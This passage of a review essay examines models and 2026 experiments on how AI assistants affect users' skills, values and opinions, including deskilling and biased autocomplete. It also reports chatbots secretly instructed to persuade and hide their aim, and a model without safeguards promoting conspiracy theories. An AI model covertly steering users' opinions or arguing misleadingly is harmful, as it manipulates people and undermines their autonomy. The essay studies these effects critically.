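Tomašev and colleagues describe the result as value lock-in, but how locked in people become depends on how society changes. After a single sudden change, the two equations predict that half the gap will close in about 14 steps without the assistant's influence, 25 steps with α at 0.1, and 80 steps with α at 0.5. In one of the simulations, a strongly influenced population seemed stuck after such a shock. But the simulation ran for only 120 more steps, and under the equations' default settings, more than a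 third of the gap would still remain at that point. Tomašev and colleagues prove that such gaps always close eventually, so lock-in after a single shock means a long delay, and the lag is permanent only if society keeps changing.

An assistant can hold people in place permanently if its maker gives it fixed values. In an extension of the model, the company's values, C, pull on the assistant's picture with strength c. If society stands still, the user's values settle at

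V = (wE + bC)/(w + b), where b = αc/(λ + c)

If α, λ and c are all 0.1 and w is 0.05, then b is also 0.05. Ana would end up halfway between the values that suited her surroundings and those the company had chosen, and would stay there as long as she used the assistant.

The harm from a stronger pull also follows from the assumptions, because E is defined as where the user ought to be and the assistant can only pull them towards their past. If society were becoming crueller, the same lag would protect people, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest weakening the pull whenever a user falls far behind E, but the assistant would then have to know which values its user ought to be moving towards. Faster updating avoids that problem. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the default lag from 40 steps to 24, although they warn that very rapid updates could make the system swing back and forth.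 If Ana became franker with her brother, an assistant that updated quickly would do less to keep her letters cheerful.

### How skill and reliance affect each other

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model abilities instead of values. With the symbols slightly changed, their equations are

dh/dt = h(1 − h)[(1 − p)(1 − h) − δph]

dp/dt = kp(1 − p)[(1 − h)² − (1 − a)²]

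Here h is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks they delegate. The AI's skill is a, δ sets how strongly the person's skill decays without practice, and k sets how quickly people adjust their reliance. The squared terms are the average errors in the person's work and in the AI's. In the first equation, skill grows with practice and shrinks with delegation. In the second, people delegate more whenever the AI does better than they do. The factors h(1 − h) and p(1 − p) keep h and p between 0 and 1.

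If Ana always delegated the same share p of her letters, her skill would settle at (1 − p)/(1 − p + δp), wherever it started. With δ = 2, delegating a fifth of them would leave her skill at about 0.67.

If she instead adjusts her reliance to the results, small differences in early habits can lead to opposite outcomes. Suppose she and the AI both have a skill of 0.5. If she delegates exactly a third of her letters, practice and decay cancel out and nothing changes. If she starts at 30%, her skill grows past the AI's, she delegates less, and she ends up writing everything herself. If she starts at 40%, her skill falls, the AI's letters look better by comparison, and she ends up delegating everything with no skill left.

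A better AI makes the second outcome more likely. If Ana and the AI both had a skill of 0.9, the tipping point would be only about 5% of her letters. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill never moves the boundary in the person's favour.

They also prove that AI can improve someone's work at first but eventually leave it worse than if they had never used AI. Suppose Ana starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her letters to an AI with a skill of 0.5. Her average error immediately falls from 0.36 to about 0.33 and eventually reaches the AI's 0.25. This looks like steady progress, but her error would have fallen to zero if she had kept practising alone.

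That comparison assumes that with practice Ana's skill would eventually have become perfect. If it would have levelled off at 0.45 without AI, her error would have stayed at about 0.30, and delegating would have given her friends better letters even though she lost the skill. The main version of the model also assumes that unused skill decays to zero, which is why she loses hers completely.

The split between two outcomes is less fragile. Huang and Vishnoi still found it when they changed the decay rule, made the AI's performance uneven, or let people learn from the AI while delegating. But it occurs only if people adjust their reliance on the AI according to performance. Someone who always wrote a fixed share of their letters because they cared about writing them would not be caught in this loop.

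### Numbers that nobody has measured

All three models show what would happen if people changed in a given way. They are not evidence that people do change that way, and changing a few numbers can reverse the result. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with equations in which two kinds of intelligence, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, support each other. AI can strengthen or weaken the effect of each on the other.

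In one set of calculations by Jolakoski and colleagues, AI makes reasoning fade up to 50% faster but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. If AI strengthens this conversion by at most 25%, reasoning falls by 5.8 points on an IQ-style scale and knowledge falls by 4.1. If the maximum is 70%, reasoning falls by 2.1 points and knowledge rises by 3.4. If it is 120%, reasoning rises by 2.3 points and knowledge by 12.2. The researchers chose these percentages to explore possible outcomes, and they know of no study that has followed people's thinking over several years of sustained AI use.

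Fitting a model to data does not necessarily show that the model is right. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses equations similar to Huang and Vishnoi's and predicts that human skill will collapse once AI reaches about 85% of human capability. Its model accounted for about 95% of the variation in the data it was fitted to, which were 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But the paper used internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and the last tests predated ChatGPT's release. Anything else that lowered scores as internet use spread, including school closures during the pandemic, could produce much the same fit.

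To estimate how much an assistant changes its users' values, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use it or go without it, and measure both groups' values repeatedly over months. They would also need to test whether users' values changed again after they stopped using the assistant, because Bob's change disappears as soon as the system stops, while the person in Carroll and colleagues' proof never changes back.

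## Experiments on reasoning and skill after using AI

Huang and Vishnoi's model assumes that people's skills fade when they delegate, but nobody has measured how quickly this happens. Several experiments from 2026 tested the simpler question of how well people manage alone when an AI assistant is taken away after a few minutes. The tasks were fractions, reading questions and logic puzzles, which are much easier to mark than personal letters.

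### Taking the assistant away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. A control group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups three more problems. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as giving up.

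People with the assistant did better than the controls while they had it and worse once it was gone. On the last three problems, they solved 57% and skipped 20%, while the controls solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that check by copying from the AI. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with the assistant, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions, on average, than the people they were compared with.

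The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy fraction problems before anyone had help. It also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which disappeared at the same point as the other group's assistant. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

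| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, controls | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In the three experiments, d was 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 for problems solved, and 0.27, 0.10 and 0.42 for skipping. The improved fractions experiment, the largest and most careful of the three, showed only a small drop in accuracy. The evidence that people gave up more easily comes mainly from the reading experiment, which had far fewer participants.

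Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up. Once an AI has finished a task in seconds, doing it alone may feel like harder work than before. People who never struggle through a problem may also not find out what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation, and participants may instead have given up because they were annoyed at losing a very capable assistant without warning. They also had no financial reason to try hard. The control group lost only a list of solutions they had already read.

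The controls had also just practised on 11 or 12 fractions by themselves. Some of the gap may therefore come from practice that the AI users missed, and the AI users may not have lost any skill they arrived with.

### Asking for hints or for the whole answer

At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the participants with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the controls, and skipped 5%. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the assistant, solved 89%.

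Asking for answers may not have caused the damage, because the groups may have differed from the start. The people who ignored the assistant practised alone, just as the controls did, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. There were only 37 of them, so this could partly be chance, but they may also have been better at fractions, or keener, in ways that three easy questions didn't detect. Similarly, the people who asked for answers may have been weaker or less interested to begin with.

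Researchers can get around this problem by randomly giving some people something that changes how they ask for help. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) did this with 704 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants practised on ten fraction problems and then tried six alone. The assistant explained how to approach a problem but gave the complete answer only when explicitly asked. One group had no assistant, another had only the assistant, and the other three had the assistant plus feedback, a reward or both.

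After each problem, the feedback described how the person had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding next time. It did not tell them to ask for less help. Psychologists call this metacognitive feedback because it is about how people monitor and direct their own thinking. The reward was points with no cash value. A correct answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer.

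| Group | Practice problems where people asked for the complete answer | Final problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and reward | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and reward | 10% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference between groups. Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (0.47) and raised the odds of solving a final problem by about half (1.51). The reward had no reliable effect on either, but it made people use the assistant less for everything. People in the reward group also reported working harder than people who received feedback.

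The feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of asking for complete answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one complete answer whether or not they got feedback. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback.

This is the best evidence so far that the harm depends on whether people ask for complete answers, because the researchers chose at random who got the feedback. But the evidence is still fairly weak. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement in test scores runs from 0.98 to 2.33, so it just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The result is statistically significant only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for an improvement rather than a change in either direction. The feedback also did not make people noticeably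 better at predicting their own scores, so it is unclear whether it improved their self-understanding or was just a useful reminder.

Access to the assistant alone did not significantly lower scores in this experiment. Maier and colleagues think this is because people had to ask explicitly for a complete answer, which fewer than 40% of the assistant-only group did. Another possible reason is that the researchers had told everyone with an assistant that they would take the final test without it, which gave them a reason to practise. The odds ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.51, so the result is compatible with a considerable loss or a modest gain.

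Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points participants lost when they asked for help. They analysed 124 American graduates who solved puzzles by arranging six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without a simulated AI assistant, and then alone again. Each request for help revealed where one object belonged. Some participants lost 0.1 points per request and others lost 0.18, while a solved puzzle earned one point. Those who lost 0.1 points asked for help 6.7 times on average, and those who lost 0.18 asked 3.3 times.

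In the last phase, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the group that had received cheap AI help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had received no help and 87 for the group that had received expensive help. Since the first phase, the number of objects placed correctly per minute had risen by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. The evidence that people improved less with cheap help than without AI is weak. If the difference is real, the group with cheap help, which used AI the most, still improved, but more slowly.

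The share of time people spent thinking before they first asked for help weakly predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. Wu and colleagues estimated that an extra minute of independent work during the 20-minute phase was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. Participants chose how long to think, so those who waited may have already been more interested in the puzzles.

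If the same pattern held for letters, Ana's third step would matter more than her second. At step two, she still worked out roughly what to write before the assistant improved it. At step three, she saw a finished draft before trying to write one herself, so she could get much less practice even if she consulted the assistant just as often.

Other people might not notice the difference. Wu and colleagues predicted people's final performance from their performance in the middle phase, and the predictions were too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. Ana's friends could make the same mistake if they judged her ability by the letters they received.

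### Accepting wrong answers

The assistants in the experiments above were set up to give correct help, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do when an assistant is sometimes wrong. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

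The first experiment had 359 participants. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the rest worked alone. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Those with access to the chatbot opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

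People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Both chatbot figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. Chatbot users' confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and it did not fall reliably as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

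Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of the work but keep reasoning about the result. Someone who asks the chatbot to do a subtraction and then checks whether the total makes sense is offloading, while someone who types in whatever price it gives is surrendering.

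When people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed it in 73% of cases, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 20% of cases they overrode it and answered correctly, which the researchers counted as offloading. In the other 7%, they rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

The 73% overstates how much the chatbot changed people's answers. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one many people give without help, and those working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered, as would someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The 14-point fall in accuracy better measures the chatbot's influence because it compares people with similar people who had no chatbot.

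Surrendering can be rational. Shaw and Nave note that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy, for instance when judging risks from a lot of data. The chatbot in their experiment was right about half the time, so people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, which was still better than working alone. If people reacted the same way at other accuracy levels, access would raise their average score as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. The researchers had to instruct the model to make mistakes, and an ordinary assistant would probably be right much more often.

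People may not know when they have deferred to a chatbot, or why. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Under this time pressure, frequent users of the chatbot solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right and 12% when it was wrong. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for participants without these incentives. But frequent users with the incentives still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong, solving 41% of the puzzles compared with 85% when it was right.

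Ana would rarely get such feedback. A puzzle has a correct answer, so researchers can work out whether the chatbot solves more of them than she does. When her assistant suggests what to write to a grieving friend, the friend will probably thank her whether the letter is good or merely adequate. Deferring to the assistant as a better judge is harder to justify when nobody has established that its judgment is better.

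### Earlier tools that did little harm

People worried about calculators for much the same reason, and the evidence is mostly reassuring. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 reports on calculator use from kindergarten to Grade 12. When pupils used calculators alongside traditional lessons, the average pupil's pencil-and-paper skills improved, except in Grade 4 (about age nine or ten), where sustained use appeared to damage basic skills.

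*Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) updated this with 53 later studies. The results most relevant to AI come from tests that pupils took without a calculator. Lower-ability pupils in all grades, and average pupils in high school, did better at paper-and-pencil work if they had used calculators in class. Average pupils in earlier grades and high-ability pupils in all grades did no better or worse at routine calculation. Problem solving improved in every grade.

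These results show that people can use a tool heavily without getting worse at the task. They are less reassuring about tools that replace practice, because these pupils still had ordinary lessons. Calculator users also still have to decide what to calculate. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, argue that earlier tools took over storage and calculation, whereas generative AI can take over composing the thought. They present this as a hypothesis with limited early support. It fits Ana's case quite well, since she still had to decide what to write when she used a spelling checker.

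For older adults, the evidence on digital technology points towards a benefit. Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, combined 57 studies of 411,430 people over 50. Those who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment and a 26% lower rate of cognitive decline. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a lifetime of using technology wore down the mind, an idea known as "digital dementia". The researchers prefer the idea of a technological reserve, in which technology helps people stay mentally active, keep in touch and remember what they have to do.

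All of these studies were observational, so the link may run partly in the other direction. Someone whose memory is failing may stop using a computer because it has become confusing. *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* reports that older Americans who stopped shopping online went on to lose memory for events faster. Stopping may have sped up the loss, or their memory may already have been failing when they stopped. People who use technology may also be richer and healthier. The link remained when Benge and Scullin accounted for these differences, but their later summary for policymakers, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (2026), lists only 15 studies that adjusted for socioeconomic status and 22 that adjusted for health.

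The studies also appeared between 2011 and 2024 and covered ordinary digital technology, so they provide little evidence about assistants that write and decide. They measured dementia diagnoses and cognitive test scores. Ana could do very well on a cognitive test and still have forgotten how to write a letter of condolence. The findings are a good reason to doubt that relying on technology generally damages the mind, but they don't show that a particular skill will last without practice.

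### Why short tests cannot show lasting loss

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes with an AI, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasted for hours or days. A person who skips a fraction problem because the assistant has just been taken away may solve it the next morning. Retesting participants a week later would help, but it would still mostly show whether they had kept what they learned in one short session. It would provide little evidence about a skill built up over twenty years.

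We also cannot predict the effects of longer use by multiplying the result. If every session with AI lowered scores by another 6 percentage points, someone who could solve 77% of fraction problems would be unable to solve any after 13 sessions. People might instead adapt after the first session, or decide to practise once they noticed a problem. Short experiments could also miss serious harm, because a well-established skill may barely change in a day but still fade over a year.

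A months-long randomised trial of the kind that could show whether assistants change people's values could also test for lasting loss of skill, if the participants were already good at a task. One group would delegate the task to AI, a second would keep doing it themselves, and a third would stop doing it altogether. The third group is needed because people also forget things they don't practise when no AI is involved. If the group that delegated declined no more than the group that stopped, the cause would be lack of practice rather than anything specific to AI.

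The researchers would also need to measure how much practice it took to recover the skill afterwards, because a skill that comes back after an afternoon is a much smaller loss than one that takes a year to rebuild. Even in the research on calculators, Ellington found too few studies of how well pupils retained their skills to draw a conclusion. Outside the laboratory, the main evidence that experts lose skills by using AI is a disputed observational study of doctors.

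### When losing a skill affects what someone values

None of these experiments measured what participants cared about, although others have tested whether AI changes people's opinions. Most people can lose some skill at fractions without any change in their values. A father who has forgotten how to multiply fractions can use his phone to work out three-quarters of a dose of medicine for his daughter, and he loves her as much as before. But he still needs enough skill to estimate the answer, so that if he types 75 instead of 0.75, he notices that the dose is a hundred times too large and could hurt her.

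Ana may need her skill at writing letters for similar reasons. When a friend wrote that she was "fine, honestly", Ana might once have noticed, while struggling to reply, that the friend was not fine. If the assistant reads the message and drafts a cheerful answer, Ana may never wonder whether her friend is fine. She also needs some sense of what comforts people to judge whether a draft is kind or glib. And if the friend rings in tears, Ana has to find something to say without a draft.

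If she could no longer do these things, she would suffer a value loss even if she still believed that comforting her friends was important, because she couldn't act on that belief. Losing the ability to spell "condolence" would not have this effect. Nor would losing the ability to write well, if she still noticed when people needed comfort and could comfort them by visiting. So the same drop in a writing test score could be trivial for one person and serious for another.

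Persistence may matter more widely than any of these skills, since looking after a friend often means carrying on with something difficult. Liu and colleagues' participants gave up on fractions and reading questions that meant nothing to them, which is weak evidence that AI users give up on their friends. Researchers could test something closer to Ana's situation by asking people to answer a difficult message from someone they care about, without help, and recording whether they notice what the message leaves unsaid and how long they keep trying.

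## Experiments on opinions and moral judgements

An assistant that drafts Ana's letters could change her opinions as well as her skills. Opinions are harder to test than fractions because the questions often have no correct answer. But researchers can ask people for an opinion, give them an AI system that favours one side, and then ask again.

### Autocomplete that takes sides

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people, using a program that suggested how to continue a sentence, as many email programs do. The researchers secretly instructed the AI model to favour one side of each issue.

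*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw AI suggestions of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing Tab. A third group read the AI's arguments as a plain list before writing. Everyone then rated their opinion on a five-point scale.

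People who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's side than people who wrote alone, which is about an eighth of the scale's range. The list contained the same arguments but had a weaker effect, so new information probably doesn't explain the whole shift, although people may skim a list and pay more attention to an argument that appears while they are typing. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words.

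In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote alone did not change their opinions, while those who saw biased AI suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions supported.

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift in opinions. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the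 researchers, as saying "nothing helped". The researchers did not test whether the new opinions lasted, so the shift could have faded within days or grown with repeated use.

### Reading a suggestion before having an idea

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how a suggestion can influence someone who rejects it. They asked 19 people to write about social media with a biased assistant, then played back each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed records of 1,291 writing sessions, 829 of them with a biased assistant, from an earlier experiment led by Maurice Jakesch. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) reports that people who used the biased assistant in that experiment were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with its bias, and more likely to say they held that view.

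People usually start writing by searching their memories for something to say. In these sessions, a suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused for about two seconds, often before they had finished a thought. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than working out what they thought. Some accepted anything that didn't contradict what they had planned to say, then made the idea more personal by adding examples from their own lives.

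Writers who rejected a suggestion did not always return to their original train of thought. Some who disagreed with the assistant wrote a reply to its point, so the suggestion still determined their topic.

The writers still felt in control because they could reject or edit anything the program suggested. One denied being influenced, citing the suggestions he or she had rejected. That writer could choose whether to accept a suggestion but had no say in which ideas the program offered.

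The records support part of this account. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. Those with a critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with a favourable one wrote more about global connections and news. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so we can be fairly confident that the suggestions caused this difference. The explanation of what people were thinking is less certain because it relies on 19 people's memories of their thoughts.

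Ana might have the same experience when she writes to a friend whose husband has died. If she pauses after the greeting, the assistant might suggest a sentence about time healing all wounds. She agrees that it often does, accepts the sentence and adds a line about her own grandmother. She doesn't get as far as remembering the afternoon when the husband mended her bicycle, which she could have written about instead.

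People may feel that an AI has expressed their opinion better than they did. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. An AI model then wrote another version based on the person's paragraph, their bullet points, or just a number from 0 to 100 showing how much they agreed with a proposal. After they had a chance to edit the AI's version, people preferred it to their own 63% of the time. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. Most people preferred the AI's version even when the AI had only the number to work from.

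Readers who didn't know which version was which rated the AI's paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. The writers had said they disliked the idea of AI making their opinions look more extreme. Röttger and colleagues therefore warned some people in a follow-up study that AI tends to do this, but the warning didn't change how often they edited or preferred the text.

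This study measured how opinions looked to readers and did not test whether the writers changed their minds. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest that approving a forceful paragraph could lead writers to conclude that they feel strongly about the issue, because, according to self-perception theory, people partly infer what they believe from what they do. Alternatively, writers may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or be swayed because one side's arguments are fresher in their minds.

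### A chatbot that pushed moral ratings

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested the moral judgements of 53 people in Hong Kong. Participants read eight short scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated each scenario from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the person's rating. For the other four, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

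| Chatbot's aim | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the rating stricter | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Make the rating more lenient | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chat about something neutral | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved the way the chatbot pushed them, but the first rating had determined the direction. The chatbot tried to raise ratings below 5 and lower those above 5, and chose at random only when the rating was exactly 5. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones, could therefore produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect. For example, someone who would normally rate the teacher at 7 might choose 8 the first time and 7 the next, which would look like successful persuasion. The neutral row can't rule this out because it combines high and low first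 ratings, which would tend to drift in opposite directions and cancel out.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by dividing the neutral scenarios into those with high and low first ratings. Immediately after the chats, neither group's ratings had changed significantly, but the ratings the chatbot had tried to move had. Regression to the mean therefore doesn't explain the immediate effect, although the shift towards leniency was only just statistically significant.

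The two-week result is less convincing. Between the second and third ratings, neutral scenarios with high first ratings also came to be rated more leniently, and the shift was larger than for the scenarios the chatbot had discussed. This would have closed some of the gap that the chatbot had opened. Because the discussed scenarios kept their lower ratings, Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted. To show this, they would need to compare the total change from first to last rating with the change in neutral scenarios that started equally high, but they only checked each interval separately.

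Another difficulty is that the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Five minutes of thinking about a scenario might have moved them the same way without any persuasion, since people may notice excuses or harms they had overlooked. The neutral chats didn't give them that time to think. A better experiment would randomise the direction of persuasion for every scenario and have some people discuss the same scenarios with an even-handed chatbot.

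The effect sizes also contain an error. For repeated ratings by the same people, one common version of Cohen's d equals the *t* statistic divided by the square root of the number of people. In their overall comparison immediately after the chats, Teng and colleagues report *t* = 3.514 for 51 people, which gives

d = 3.514 / √51 ≈ 0.49

Teng and colleagues report 0.181. Their other results suggest that they reported the standard deviation of the changes (how much the changes varied between people) instead of d. The d is the average change divided by this standard deviation. When the chatbot encouraged stricter ratings, the average rise was 1.25 points and the reported "d" was 1.576, so the actual d would be 1.25 / 1.576 ≈ 0.79. After two weeks, it would be 1.48 / 2.269 ≈ 0.65. They say the effect grew stronger over time, but with this correction it did not grow in the stricter condition. Their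 tests also found no significant difference between the second and third ratings.

Because participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, the researchers infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion. This is weak evidence, since people can like someone who is obviously trying to change their minds. A better test would have been to ask participants whether the chatbot had favoured a stricter or more lenient judgement.

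The study is reasonable evidence that a short conversation can immediately change a moral judgement. It provides little evidence that anyone's moral values changed, although the title also refers to values. People can change their rating of one teacher's behaviour without changing how they judge other cases. Even for the same scenarios, the chatbot had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved.

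### Persuasion and learning

Changing one's mind in conversation is often good. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which people talked with an AI model that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in the theory fell considerably, and the effect lasted at least two months.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why talking to an AI weakens belief in conspiracy theories, in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, confidence fell by 10.9 points when the AI answered with evidence and arguments, and by 3.8 points when the researchers told it to persuade people without using either. In the second, confidence fell by 14.6 points after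 the full conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's belief, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Evidence therefore seems to cause most of the fall, as we would expect if people were learning.

But evidence can also be false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI model argue for or against it. Their first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two changes was small enough to be due to chance. People rated the model higher on new information and strength of argument when it argued for the theory.

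In a later experiment, the researchers told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in a conspiracy by 4.6 points when arguing for it, compared with 11.9 for the same model without that instruction. When arguing against a conspiracy, it lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before. Only 5.9% of its claims in favour of conspiracies were now clearly false, but it still misled people to some extent by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context.

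Learning therefore requires responding to evidence that is true and that represents what is known reasonably fairly. Suppose Ana's assistant tells her that her brother answers short letters faster than long ones. If that is all the relevant evidence, she has learned something useful. But if he also keeps and rereads her long letters, and the assistant has a message in which he says so, then mentioning only the reply times gives her the wrong idea about her brother, even though everything the assistant tells her is true.

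Biased autocomplete is harder to classify. One suggestion was that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and someone who had never heard that argument might reasonably give it some weight. But the program presented only one side, and most writers thought it was balanced. It also influenced writers more than a list of the same arguments did, and that extra influence is hard to justify as learning.

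### Why some warnings work

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a disclosure that worked where other warnings failed. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some received no notice, some saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and others saw the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions. These instructions included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to hide its aim.

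| Experiment | What people learned | Shift with this information | Shift without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The suggestions are biased | No smaller | Towards the AI's side |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | The AI will try to change your mind | 9.1 points | 10.9 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | You are talking to an AI | 13.1 points | 12.6 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's position, method and orders to hide its aim | 6.3 points | 12.6 points |

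The AI label probably failed because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. The full instructions told people something new and specific. The instructions may also have made people indignant about the secrecy, since participants rated the conversation as more manipulative, although they reported no more anger. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed everything together, so their experiment can't show which part mattered. A conversation may also be easier to resist than autocomplete, because people can consider a chatbot's argument before replying, whereas a suggestion interrupts them while they write.

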